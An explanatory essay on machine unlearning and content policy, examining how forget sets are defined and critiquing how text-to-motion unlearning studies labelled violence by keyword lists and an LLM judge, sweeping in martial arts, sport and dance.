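# Separating harmful from legitimate uses in machine unlearning and content policy

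## What is a forget set, and why is it hard to draw when harmful and legitimate acts look alike?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove specific knowledge or abilities. Computer scientists first worked on it to protect privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, but the company may already have trained a model on it. Researchers have since tried to remove abilities they consider dangerous, such as helping to build weapons or animating violent movement. Content policies, the written rules on what a platform will host or an AI system will produce, have a similar aim but don't change the model itself. Much of the material is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so someone has to decide which examples count as harmful.

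A model of this kind uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. A language model turns text into more text. A text-to-motion model turns a written description, such as "a person walks in a circle", into a three-dimensional human movement. Training searches for parameter values that keep the model's errors small on a finite collection of examples. A trained model is useful because it generalises to inputs that were not in that collection, but no one can point to where a given example ended up in the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an administrator can find a record and erase it. To be certain that an example is gone from a model, a developer has to remove it from the data and train again.

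### The formal split

The forget set, D_f, is the part of the training dataset D that represents what the model should lose. The retain set, D_r = D \ D_f (the backslash means "without"), contains everything else and represents what the model should keep. The surest way to unlearn D_f is to discard the model and train a new one on D_r alone. Researchers usually use this retain-only model as the standard of success, because examples left out of training cannot have shaped its parameters. It also gives testers a definite point of comparison, which is useful because a low score on questions about the forgotten material does not alone show whether a model has lost the knowledge, learned to refuse, or been damaged so badly that it fails at most things.

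Training involves chance, in the starting values and in the order of the examples, so the same data give a slightly different model each time. The comparison therefore has to be between distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition in two strengths. Unlearning is exact if its results have the same probability distribution as the results of retraining on D_r, and approximate if the two distributions lie within an agreed tolerance. A common way to state the tolerance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained one. For every set M of possible models,

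Pr[U ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ M] + δ,

and the same must hold with U and R exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, which is why anyone bothers with approximations. Often there is no retrained model to compare with either, and Yoon and colleagues then ask researchers to name the substitute they used and defend it.

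Under this standard, a retain-only model may still do what its developers wanted to prevent. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After retraining without those three, the model still recognises the two circles because the dataset contains many others. It fails on the star because there were few other stars. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case, the image generator CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it without any unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it still draws a recognisable Mickey because it learned from people's own photographs. Even a perfect unlearning method can therefore leave an unwanted ability in place if the model can learn it from data outside the forget set.

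### Records and harms

When a person asks for the removal of their own records, what belongs in D_f is largely a matter of fact. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the cleanest version of this case in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, fine-tuned two small language models on the whole set, and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors with four unlearning methods. Since the authors appear nowhere else, the forget set contained every trace of them. A statistical test then compared how strongly each unlearned model and a retain-only model favoured true answers over false ones. No method passed with two authors to forget. With more, the methods that did better on the test left the models unusable.

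That last result is an example of collateral loss, which is damage to legitimate abilities caused by removing harmful or unwanted ones. The methods are early, and the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The design is still instructive because it omits the problem of finding a forget set. Maini and colleagues supply the exact set, and they say that finding one in the real world is a separate challenge.

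Even with personal records, it can be unclear what to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person stands in the background. But these are marginal cases, and the central ones are clear. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, rate privacy as the most workable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable data points.

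A harm doesn't come with a list of data to delete. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose the ability to help with bombs. Yoon and colleagues ask whether the target is only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and they point out that the answer can't be found in the training data. Someone has to make that policy choice. Yoon and colleagues would therefore keep the term "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data and call the removal of harms something else.

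Triantafillou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but reverse the names. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. They judge unlearning against a model that never trained on any example of the behaviour. They concede that collecting every example may be impossible in practice, and that a partial sample does not determine which behaviour it represents.

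A folder of kicking clips might be a sample of violence, of martial arts, or of movements on one leg. An unlearning method that generalises beyond the folder has to extend to some wider category, and the clips alone do not determine which one.

For language models, retraining without the forget set can fail as a standard for unlearning. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that in practice the forget set need not come from the model's training data; developers may assemble new examples of what they want the model to forget. If none of those examples was in D, then D \ D_f is simply D, and retraining on it would reproduce the original model.

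### One kick in five settings

Take a high kick, aimed at about the height of a head. The comparison below is an illustration and rests on no measurement.

| Setting | What the foot meets | Consent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taekwondo class | A pad, or a partner in protective gear | Both people agreed to train | Sport and practice |
| Dance | Air | No one else is at risk | Expression |
| Film fight | Air, close to another actor | The actors rehearsed it together | The look of violence |
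| Self-defence lesson | A pad in the instructor's hands | The instructor invited it | Readiness to stop an attacker |
| Assault | A person | None | Injury |

Some differences between these kicks are visible in the movement. A dancer may hold the leg at the top, a film actor stops short, and an attacker is likely to drive through the target. These signs are unreliable, because a taekwondo student practises a kick that would work on an opponent, and a good film fight copies an assault as closely as the actors' safety allows. Consent and purpose are not visible in the movement, and the target is only partly visible, through distance and follow-through.

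Motion datasets preserve some of these features much better than others. *MoGIC* (2025), a motion generator, uses 21 collections converted to a single format with 22 joints, 30 frames per second and a maximum length of ten seconds. A full-length clip of one body is therefore 300 frames of 22 points, or 6,600 positions. These positions capture speed, height and a held leg, and might capture a target if the recording includes a second body, but they don't record purpose or consent.

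Captions could still record a movement's purpose, consent and target. HumanML3D, a widely used collection, pairs 14,616 motions with 44,970 written descriptions, according to *Text-to-Motion Retrieval* (2023), but descriptions in this field often only narrate the body's movements, such as a few steps forward, a turn and a few steps back. *SnapMoGen* (2025) instructed 55 annotators to cover up to ten aspects of each clip, including action, style, speed, body parts and context. Their captions therefore record some of the setting, but purpose, consent and target are not on the list. The annotators also worked from videos of an animated character, so they presumably inferred the context from the movement. And the performers had received instructions before the recording, so any attack in such a collection is itself a performance and strictly belongs in the film-fight row.

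Better annotation would help only to a limited extent. *Hierarchical Motion Captioning Utilizing External Text Data Source* (2025) notes that one motion can fit several high-level captions, depending on the context, and describes this as a fundamental limitation of all motion-captioning systems.

In *Human Motion Unlearning*, De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they tried to remove violence from text-to-motion models. Their dataset pairs text captions with motions. They put the pairs with violent captions in the forget set, D_f, and the rest in the retain set, D_r, and trained reference models on D_r alone. The prompts they use to show their methods suppressing violence include "A person practices a taekwondo high kick." They acknowledge in their ethical statement that the same motion could be appropriate in martial arts training and harmful in other settings.

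The formal split does not prevent this, because it divides motion-caption pairs rather than movements. Two clips with the same motion but different captions can fall on opposite sides, so D_f and D_r can both contain the kick even though they share no pair. A model trained only on D_r could then learn the kick from the dance clips, as the model in the shapes example learned circles from the circles that were left. Sorting by movement alone fails when a class kick and an assault have the same coordinates, because no rule based only on coordinates can sort both correctly.

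### The same problem in virology

An explanation of how a virus enters human cells helps a vaccine researcher, but the same explanation might help someone who wants a weapon. Bogen and colleagues allow that some material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, is so closely tied to harm that removing it from the data is an option. Most material is less closely linked to harm. They observe that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but that removing all school chemistry for that reason would be far too broad. The danger also depends on the reader, because a detail that is harmless on its own may be the one piece a well-prepared person lacks.

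Knowledge is harder to sort than movement because facts combine. Barez and colleagues describe four kinds of target, in order of increasing difficulty: individual data points, general knowledge spread over many examples, knowledge whose safety depends on context, and abilities that arise from combining basic skills and can't be traced to any particular example. For these abilities, there may be no document that clearly belongs in the forget set. People who build tests for hazardous knowledge, such as the WMDP question set, still have to choose what to target.

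Text has one advantage over joint coordinates, since a question can reveal its purpose. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) uses this by pairing each of 2,583 harmful answers on 68 dual-use concepts, such as fraud and encryption, with a benign answer on the same concept. The harmful answers form the forget set and the benign ones form the retain set. The paper scores models by their helpfulness on benign questions minus their harmfulness on harmful ones. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a retain-only model scored 0.62 and the best of four unlearning methods scored 0.31.

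When the examples come with their context, a model can learn one side of a concept without the other, and unlearning after training achieves about half that separation. The comparison probably overstates the separation somewhat. One AI model wrote the harmful answers and a newer one wrote the benign answers, so the trained model may be separating them partly by style. Kale and Harris also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism.

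### Where the line can go, and how it can go wrong

Developers can try to separate harmful from legitimate uses in the training data, in the trained model, or in the rules that apply when people use the system. Data filtering removes material before the model learns it. The developer can inspect each example at this stage but does not know who will eventually use the model, and Kale and Harris note that filtering out a dual-use concept also removes its benign uses. Unlearning changes the trained model for every user of that version, including both the dance teacher and the attacker. Rules at the point of use, such as content policies and automatic filters on requests and outputs, can depend on the wording of a request and sometimes on the identity of the person making it. Of the three approaches, only this one could take into account the setting of a particular kick. But a filter leaves the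 ability in the model, and when a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Any forget set can fail by leaving harmful abilities in the model or by removing legitimate ones. Bogen and colleagues illustrate both failures with Spiderman. A developer who deletes only the copyrighted images may miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. One who deletes everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue will probably remove Spiderman, along with much else.

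*Confess What You Know* (2026) reports the same two failures in language models. An incomplete forget request left memorised material behind. Padding a request with material the model had never learned did little to improve forgetting and accounted for most of the damage to what the model should have kept. The finding concerns memorised facts, where there is a right answer about what the model has learned. With harms, people may also disagree about what belongs in the request.

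*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) proposes to avoid the forget set altogether. It argues that a fixed list of harmful examples will always miss other kinds of harmful requests, so developers should list only what the model must keep and remove the rest. This guards well against leaving harmful material in the model, but the retain set must then cover everything worth keeping. If nobody thinks to include taekwondo, the model loses that too. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists defining what to erase and what to preserve among the field's persistent challenges. Barez and colleagues expect developers to have to redraw the target several times as they discover new forms that the harm can take.

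## How did researchers decide which movements count as violent?

To build their forget sets, De Matteis and colleagues wrote a list of violent words and searched the captions of two public motion collections for them. They labeled clips with a match as violent and the rest as safe. The labels therefore depend entirely on how people described the clips, not on the movements themselves.

### A list of words

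The smaller collection, HumanML3D, holds about 15,000 motion-capture clips. According to *MotionDuet* (2026), a motion generator that uses the collection, the clips cover daily tasks, sports, acrobatics and artistic performances. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, described each clip in three or four sentences, averaging twelve words each. Motion-X has about 81,000 clips, each with one caption. It combines several earlier datasets and includes clips from web videos.

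A clip belongs to the forget set if at least one of its captions contains a word from a list that includes words for punching, kicking, beating and stabbing. All other clips belong to the retain set.

By this rule, 7.7% of HumanML3D clips are violent, or roughly 1,100 clips. Kicking is the largest class at 3.4%, followed by punching at 1.7%. In Motion-X, the share is 14.9%, or roughly 12,000 clips, with weapons at 5.0% and kicking at 4.9%. The violent classes in Motion-X also include martial arts such as kung fu and taekwondo. The words "beat" in HumanML3D and "stab" in Motion-X each account for less than 0.2% of clips.

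De Matteis and colleagues take the higher share of violent movements in Motion-X as a sign that the risk grows as datasets do, especially when the clips come from uncurated sources. Their numbers fit a simpler explanation equally well. Web video contains a lot of sport, and once taekwondo counts as violence, a collection with more taekwondo classes is more violent by definition.

Because one match is enough, a clip is also more likely to count as violent when more people describe it. Suppose a clip shows someone swinging a leg, and each writer has a 30% chance of calling it a kick. With one caption, the clip has a 30% chance of entering the forget set. With three independent captions, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Writers who watch the same clip are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but it still raises the chance that borderline clips in HumanML3D are included. The number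 of captions can't explain the higher share in Motion-X, where each clip has only one.

The label also covers the whole clip. If someone walks across a room, turns and kicks once, the walk and the turn go into the forget set along with the kick. De Matteis and colleagues recognise this and test whether a model can drop the violent part of a sequence while keeping the rest.

### Five invented captions

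The table applies the rule to five invented captions, using only the words for punching, kicking, beating and stabbing.

| Invented caption | Match | Set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person practises a karate front kick, then returns to a ready stance. | kick | Forget | Sport counts as violence |
| A person jogs forward and kicks a ball. | kick | Forget | Play counts as violence |
| An actor rehearses a punch that stops short of his partner's face. | punch | Forget | Staged violence counts as violence |
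| A person lunges and drives both palms into someone's chest. | none | Retain | An assault counts as safe |
| A person sways to the beat with loose arms. | beat | Forget | A dance counts as violence because a word has two meanings |

The karate drill and the ball are false alarms on any ordinary understanding of violence. On the page that hosts their code, De Matteis and colleagues illustrate the removal of violence with a prompt similar to the ball caption, "A man does a run-up to kick something lying on the ground." The "something" could be a person, but a run-up suggests a football at least as strongly.

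Whether it is an error to count the rehearsed punch as violent depends on what the developer wants to prevent. If the developer is worried that people will use the model to make violent animations, a convincing stage punch should be removed, because an animation only shows what violence looks like. If the developer is worried about injury, the actor's punch is harmless, like the dance. De Matteis and colleagues mention both kinds of risk, in animation and in robotics, but the word list does not distinguish between them.

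A keyword search can also miss violent motions, because a caption can describe an attack through the movements of the body without using a violent verb. *A Cross Dataset Study for Text based 3D Human Motion Retrieval* (2024) used the language model Llama-2 to reword motion descriptions and create more varied training text. For the one-word label "Punch", the results included "A person thrusts one fist forward then pulls it back." A search for "punch" would miss that sentence, and a real clip with such a caption would end up in the retain set if its other captions also contained no listed word. De Matteis and colleagues describe their reference models, trained only on the retain set, as having learned from violence-free motions, but strictly, the models learned from motions whose captions contain no listed word.

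The mistake over "beat" is the least important of these. The word appears in less than 0.2% of HumanML3D, so even if every match were about music, fewer than 30 clips would be in the wrong set. "Kick" accounts for about 500 clips, so the rule's accuracy in HumanML3D depends mostly on what the people in those clips were doing. Finding out would require checking a sample of them by hand.

### A language model as judge

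In *SafeMo*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model for the sorting instead of a word search, which ignores the rest of the sentence. They object that keyword lists miss harm that a caption only implies, and that deleting the offending word distorts the caption's meaning. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and gave it written rules and a few worked examples.

The model sorts each caption into one of three levels. Level 1 captions are safe, with no "toxic intent" related to violence, crime and the like. Level 2 captions are violent in part, and level 3 captions are violent or criminal as a whole. Levels 2 and 3 therefore differ mainly in how much of the caption is harmful, so a long description that includes a brief stabbing could get a lower level than a caption that describes only punches.

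Captions at level 1 keep their original movements. For level 2, the language model rewrites only the harmful part. For level 3, it writes a new, "positive" description. In Wang and colleagues' example, a man who punches someone with his right fist instead gives a friendly wave with his right hand. Two motion generators then produce movements to match the new text. By the paper's counts, the finished dataset has about 1,300 more captions and 2,600 more movements than HumanML3D.

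When the judge misclassifies a clip, the mistake therefore also creates new training material. Wang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the classifier is "slightly oversensitive". They found a few captions about sport or dance at level 2, including golf and "dancing with crazy legs", but don't say how often this happens.

The paper's opening illustration presents one misfire as a successful rewrite. The original caption describes a man who steps forward, takes a dart from his left hand and throws it overhand. In the "safe" version, he stretches his arm and then makes an overhand motion with his hand. The throwing action is more or less still there. HumanML3D recorded only the thrower's body, so the rewrite mostly removed a word for an object that was never in the movement data.

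The appendix illustrates ten more "unsafe" prompts. Six involve kicks, three involve throws, and the last is "a person is practicing karate moves across the floor." In one of the throwing prompts, the person is imitating a quarterback with a football. In one of the kicking prompts, the person walks forward with exaggerated backward kicks at every step, which sounds more like a comic walk than an attack. None of the ten includes a victim, an injury or a named weapon. The definition of level 1 depends on intent, so the karate practice and the football throw should have counted as safe.

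The ten kicking prompts may not all have come from the language model, because Wang and colleagues also used a keyword rule. They rebuilt this rule to compare their method with the earlier one, since De Matteis and colleagues had not yet released their code. They compiled their own list of harmful actions, reduced the words in each caption to their dictionary forms, and looked for exact matches. Although Wang and colleagues criticise word lists, their main comparison still uses one to define the forget set.

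The two papers disagree about throwing. De Matteis and colleagues used "throw" in an appendix as an example of a non-violent action, to show that their method also works on harmless movements. Throwing appears in 4.8% of clips, about as many as kicking, so the disagreement affects more than a few unusual cases. A developer who combined the two papers' methods would have to decide whether to protect throws or remove them.

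Wang and colleagues showed generated movements to fifty participants, who rated how thoroughly the unsafe content had been removed. Of these, 98% agreed that the stronger version of the method had removed it. But the researchers took the labels as given, so participants could agree that a karate move had disappeared without believing it was dangerous.

### Can a caption tell sport from assault?

A current language model would probably not classify golf as violent. But a better model might not solve the harder cases, since it could use only the caption.

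The movement data can't make up for a vague caption. HumanML3D stores 263 numbers for each frame, covering joint positions, rotations, velocities and foot contacts, but none of them represents an opponent, a ball or a room. The collection also leaves out clothing and surface textures, as an earlier version of the same motion-generation paper, *MotionDuet* (2025), points out, so there is no karate belt or boxing glove to indicate the setting.

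That leaves about twelve words of text per caption, and much of that usually describes limbs and directions. Still, some captions include the purpose of a movement. *Go to Zero* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project on generating motion from a very large dataset, includes a caption in which a person swings a sword "in a choreographed motion". "Practices" in the taekwondo prompt and "practicing" in the karate prompt also indicate purpose. A careful reader could use these words to separate training and performance from attack. The keyword rule ignores them, because a match on one word decides the classification whatever the other words are. The karate prompt is a different kind of failure, because a paper with a language model available still treated the movement as unsafe.

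Other captions don't give enough information to tell whether the movement is violent. Two of the ten "unsafe" prompts in *SafeMo* describe a person who looks to one side and then "kicks something", which could be a ball, a door or a man on the ground. The most accurate label for these prompts would be "unclear", but neither paper's scheme has that category.

Some captions also add context that the movement data can't support. De Matteis and colleagues test their models on the prompt "A man boxes against an enemy, he dodges and then punches him." In their data format, such a clip would contain only the man. If someone wrote this kind of caption after watching a lone figure box the air, the enemy is a guess. A different writer might have called the same clip a boxing workout, so the label would depend on what the writer imagined.

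To test whether a model had unlearned the concept of a kick as well as the word, De Matteis and colleagues had GPT-4 reword violent prompts in milder language. They present one result, "A man swings back and forth his right leg," as implicitly violent. The sentence counts as violent only because of the prompt it came from, and a reader who hadn't seen that prompt would probably picture a warm-up exercise.

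A caption can distinguish sport from assault if its writer knew the setting and mentioned it. The published labels don't record which captions mention the setting, so nobody can tell from the percentages how much of the forget set a better reader could identify as legitimate.

A clip's source dataset might also have helped indicate its setting, because a clip from a collection of exercise videos is unlikely to show an assault. Motion-X originally kept its source datasets separate, but De Matteis and colleagues flattened that structure to match the format of HumanML3D. The keyword rule cannot take a clip's source into account.

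Video can make it easier to judge whether a movement is violent, since it can show the opponent, the referee and the padded floor. But *FOMO* (2026), a method for removing concepts from video generators, doesn't address which movements are harmful. Its tests of movement use six targets: running, walking, jumping, dancing, fighting and sticking out the tongue. Each has a chosen replacement, such as standing for dancing or a friendly conversation for fighting. Dancing is included with no suggestion that it is dangerous. This is a more transparent way to test an unlearning method, because success doesn't depend on a contested label. A developer who wanted to remove only harmful fighting would still have to decide whether that included boxing matches.

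### The case for a wide definition

De Matteis and colleagues acknowledge that violent movement has legitimate uses, for animators for example. They respond that they are concerned with open models, which anyone can download, and particularly with models that might control robots. They add that a developer could release a "safe" version to the public and keep the full one for professionals. On this view, a false alarm does less harm than it seems to, because the people who most need a stage punch can get it from the full version. That may be true of a film studio, but it is harder to believe of a taekwondo teacher who wants to animate a lesson and has no reason to think of herself as a professional user of motion models.

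The argument about robots gives the wide definition better support. A humanoid robot that performs a high kick in a kitchen can injure someone whether the caption was about training or fighting, so purpose matters much less and it makes some sense to label the movement alone. But the test should then be something like force and reach. That test would flag a golf swing, so the classifier's oversensitivity to golf would be appropriate for robots. It would also flag a two-handed shove, although the keyword rule doesn't flag the invented caption for one. The listed words describe aggression, so they fit a concern with aggression much better than a concern with heavy limbs moving fast near people.

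The project can also be read more modestly, as a test of whether a method can remove a broad category from a motion model. For that purpose the exact boundary hardly matters, because almost any consistent category will do, and "clips whose captions contain these words" is consistent. De Matteis and colleagues present violence as a case study, chosen because it is common in the data and ranges from a single punch to long sequences, whereas other sensitive movements were too rare to test systematically. The boundary matters more when the same labels are used to support claims about safety. If a method removes everything described as a kick, it has shown that it can make the model forget a category, but the labels don't measure how much safer the model has become.

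De Matteis and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their ethical statement, writing that their definition of violence "reflects particular cultural assumptions" that may not hold in other contexts. They also warn that people could misuse methods like theirs to censor legitimate content or erase the representation of cultural practices. Their own Motion-X labels come close to an example. Kung fu and taekwondo appear in the breakdown of violent content, although both are cultural practices with long traditions of teaching and display, and taekwondo is an Olympic sport.

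The researchers don't offer a better definition, but they recommend against using text-to-motion models in critical applications, with or without unlearning, unless there are several layers of safety controls and someone has assessed whether the model suits the particular use. The assessor could at least find out whether the model was going into a martial arts app or a household robot, which the people who wrote the captions could not have known.

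## What happens to sport and dance when violent movement is removed from a model?

An unlearning method that works as intended will remove taekwondo if a word list has put it in the forget set. Dance and most other sports stay in the retain set, and the effect on them depends on how much they share with kicks and punches inside the model. Researchers have measured the damage to safe movement as a whole on two datasets. The damage was small on one, but on the other, every method that removed much violence also clearly damaged safe movement. Neither set of results includes a separate figure for sport, dance or stage combat.

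### Movement as a sequence of codes

De Matteis and colleagues worked with two text-to-motion models, MoMask and BAMM. Both assemble a movement from a fixed stock of short pieces, much as a writer assembles words from an alphabet. The component responsible is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. Its encoder turns a recorded clip into a series of vectors z_1, …, z_T, each a list of numbers that summarises a brief stretch of movement. Its codebook holds N learned vectors, the codes c_1, …, c_N. For each z_t, the model finds the nearest code,

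k_t = argmin_j ‖z_t − c_j‖,

and keeps only its number. The clip becomes a list such as 17, 17, 140, 52. A decoder turns the list back into a moving body, and training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together so that the result stays close to the original clip.

A second network, a transformer, learns which lists of codes go with which descriptions. Given a prompt, it predicts a list of codes, and the decoder turns them into movement.

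De Matteis and colleagues' own method assumes that a single code stands for a recognisable action. In their March 2025 preprint, they tested this by taking harmless prompts and inserting codes they had linked to kicking. Code 140 made the animated figure kick high with the left leg, and code 344 made it kick lower with the right. Two codes are not much evidence about a whole codebook, but they make the assumption plausible. They also show the method's limits in separating harm from sport, because code 140 stands for a high kick in any setting.

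### Latent Code Replacement

The method, Latent Code Replacement (LCR), looks for codes that are common in violent clips and rare in safe ones, and overwrites them. For each code k, it counts the clips in which the code appears at least once. Writing N_k(D_f) for the count in the forget set and N_k(D_r) for the count in the retain set, the score is

s_k = N_k(D_f) / N_k(D_r).

The developer chooses a number K. LCR then replaces the K highest-scoring codes with a randomly chosen safe code, plus a little noise so the replacements are not identical. This takes about 15 seconds, whereas retraining MoMask on the safe clips takes about a day.

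Suppose a forget set has 100 clips and a retain set has 1,000. The numbers here are invented.

| Code | Forget clips containing it | Retain clips containing it | s_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a fist snaps straight forward | 40 | 5 | 40/5 = 8 |
| B: an arm draws back behind the shoulder | 45 | 90 | 45/90 = 0.5 |

Code B represents drawing the arm back. It appears in more violent clips than code A because people make this movement before a punch. They also make it before a throw, so B appears in many safe clips and gets a low score. With K = 1, LCR replaces only A, so the model can still produce throws.

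Suppose the developer agrees with Wang and colleagues, whose examples of unsafe prompts include throws, and moves 80 of those 90 retain clips into the forget set. Code B now appears in 125 forget clips and 10 retain clips. Its score rises to 12.5, ahead of code A, although none of the movements has changed. Each relabelled clip raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so the score is very sensitive to labelling mistakes.

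The same arithmetic applies to the high kick. A dance clip protects the code for that movement if its caption mentions a raised leg, because the clip adds to the retain count, but if the caption says "kick", the clip adds to the forget count instead. The ranking also has no built-in cutoff, so if K is larger than the number of codes specific to violence, LCR goes on to replace codes shared with other movements.

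LCR doesn't change the transformer. When a user asks for a kick, the transformer still picks code 140, but the decoder now receives a different vector and produces a different movement. The same thing happens if the transformer picks code 140 for a dance prompt.

### Methods borrowed from image generation

De Matteis and colleagues compared LCR with three existing methods for removing concepts from image generators. One of them, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), replaces the matrix that MoMask and BAMM use to convert the encoded prompt into a form the motion network can use. The new matrix treats "punch someone" as the old one treated a harmless target, such as an empty prompt. The calculation also penalises changes to a list of protected concepts and to the matrix as a whole. A developer could put taekwondo practice on the protected list, but its encoding is probably close to that of an attack,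 so the matrix would have to change the output for one while preserving it for the other.

The prompt that replaces a violent one affects how much safe movement the model loses. In the preprint, De Matteis and colleagues tried redirecting violent prompts to "walk", "stand" and an empty prompt. The empty prompt did the least damage and "walk" did the most.

RECE extends UCE. After UCE has redirected a concept, nearby encodings may still produce the unwanted movement, so RECE searches for them, redirects them too, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. This should help against reworded prompts, but it could also redirect legitimate movements such as a martial arts drill, whose encoding is probably close to that of a kick.

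ESD trains the model further to move its response to an unwanted concept away from the original and towards a safe one. De Matteis and colleagues also included ordinary fine-tuning, which briefly continues training on safe clips alone.

### How the tests score a model

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a group of generated movements differs from a group of real ones. An encoder reduces each movement to a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features in the two groups. A low FID means that the two groups are similar. FID does not measure whether any particular movement matches its prompt.

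R@1 measures how often generated movements match their captions. A matching model compares each movement with its true caption and 31 wrong ones, and R@1 is the proportion of movements for which the true caption is closest. Random guessing would give 1/32, or about 0.03.

De Matteis and colleagues devised MM-Safe for violent prompts. It measures the distance between a generated movement and its caption after masking the violent words, so "A person gives a kick" becomes "A person gives a ***". A lower score is meant to show that the model kept the harmless part of the request. The measure works best with long captions. If a caption describes someone walking across a room and then kicking, the walk is still there to compare with after the kick is masked, but almost nothing is left of a caption that describes only a kick.

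On safe prompts, a good model has a low FID and a high R@1. On violent prompts, De Matteis and colleagues want both scores close to those of the retain-only model, rather than as bad as possible.

### Results on the two datasets

The table gives R@1 for MoMask, as De Matteis and colleagues reported it in the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

| Model | HumanML3D, violent prompts | HumanML3D, safe prompts | Motion-X, violent prompts | Motion-X, safe prompts |
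|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.176 | 0.520 | 0.322 | 0.384 |
| Retain-only | 0.118 | 0.512 | 0.172 | 0.321 |
| LCR | 0.124 | 0.508 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| UCE | 0.135 | 0.497 | 0.148 | 0.275 |
| RECE | 0.148 | 0.493 | 0.221 | 0.332 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.150 | 0.501 | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| ESD | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.029 | 0.032 |

LCR did well on HumanML3D. It lowered R@1 on violent prompts from 0.176 to 0.124, about nine tenths of the way to the retain-only model's score, while R@1 on safe prompts fell only from 0.520 to 0.508. The retain-only model also scored lower on safe prompts, at 0.512. BAMM gave a similar result. R@1 fell from 0.180 to 0.120 on violent prompts, close to the retain-only score of 0.112, and stayed at 0.519 on safe prompts.

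The scores on violent prompts should be read with some caution, because even the original MoMask did poorly on them. If the 31 wrong captions also come from the forget set, many describe similar kicks, and the matching model can easily pick the wrong one. The retain-only model also scored almost four times chance, perhaps because it matched the harmless parts of the captions or learned something like a kick from clips whose captions never used the word.

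LCR removed hardly any violent movement on Motion-X. R@1 on violent prompts fell from 0.322 to 0.317, a change smaller than the uncertainty the paper gives for either figure, while the retain-only model scored 0.172. R@1 on safe prompts was also nearly unchanged, at 0.381 against 0.384.

De Matteis and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that LCR's MM-Safe score on Motion-X, where lower is better, was 16.3% lower than the next-best method's. The original model scored 9.291, slightly better than LCR's 9.364, and the retain-only model scored 10.426, worse than both. On this dataset, a model that still produces violence therefore gets a better MM-Safe score than one that never trained on it. LCR probably scored well because it changed the original model so little.

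The other methods did change the model, but they also made safe movement worse. Fine-tuning, RECE and UCE all brought R@1 on violent prompts much closer to the retain-only score, or below it, but lowered R@1 on safe prompts by 0.047, 0.052 and 0.109 respectively. ESD reduced both scores to about chance, so the model's movements no longer had any measurable connection with the prompts. A developer choosing among these methods for Motion-X could keep nearly everything, including the violence, or remove much of the violence and make safe movement noticeably worse.

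The retain-only model was also worse than the original on safe movement, with an R@1 of 0.321 against 0.384 and an FID of 11.658 against 3.697. One explanation is that the original model learned more than violence from the excluded clips, which include martial arts and the steps and turns around each kick. But the gap in R@1 was much smaller in the preprint, at 0.332 against 0.344, so some of the larger gap may come from differences in training or testing. If the larger gap is real, even perfect removal of these clips would make the model worse at safe movements.

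De Matteis and colleagues also used LCR to remove one violent word at a time. For "kick" on HumanML3D, FID on the remaining clips was 0.047, close to the original model's 0.041. For "beat", which appears in fewer than 30 clips, it was 0.201, nearly five times the original figure, although they conclude that safe actions were unaffected. One possible reason for the increase is that such a small forget set has few codes of its own, so LCR also replaced codes that other movements needed.

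Removing "kick" from Motion-X raised FID on the remaining clips from the original model's 3.697 to 5.593. The table with these results and the main table give slightly different figures for removing all violence from Motion-X, with no explanation, so small differences on that dataset deserve little weight.

### When a loss counts as success

These scores improve when a model loses the motions in the forget set, including a taekwondo kick if the set contains a clip of one. The figure of 0.124 on HumanML3D therefore reflects both the removal of any actual assault and the loss of any sport or performance that the word list caught. On Motion-X, a method that removed taekwondo and kung fu completely would score better than one that kept them.

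They treat the loss the same way in their illustrations. For prompts that include the taekwondo high kick, they report that UCE and RECE either still hint at violence or leave the figure standing still, whereas LCR keeps the general movement without the undesirable part. That part is the kick, which a taekwondo teacher would want to show.

The paper also shows LCR suppressing the reworded prompt about a man swinging his right leg, and presents this as evidence that the method does not depend on violent words. It is equally good evidence of collateral loss, since a physiotherapist or dance teacher might type the same sentence. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is the closest these results come to directly testing a legitimate user's request.

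A loss to dance should appear in the retain-set scores, but these are averages over thousands of clips. Suppose dance makes up 3% of the retain set, and R@1 for dance falls from 0.52 to 0.12 while everything else stays the same. The average falls by 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012, which is the whole drop De Matteis and colleagues reported for LCR on HumanML3D. A tiny loss spread evenly over every kind of movement could produce the same drop, and the published average can't distinguish between the two cases. Dance probably did not lose that much, but the results don't rule it out.

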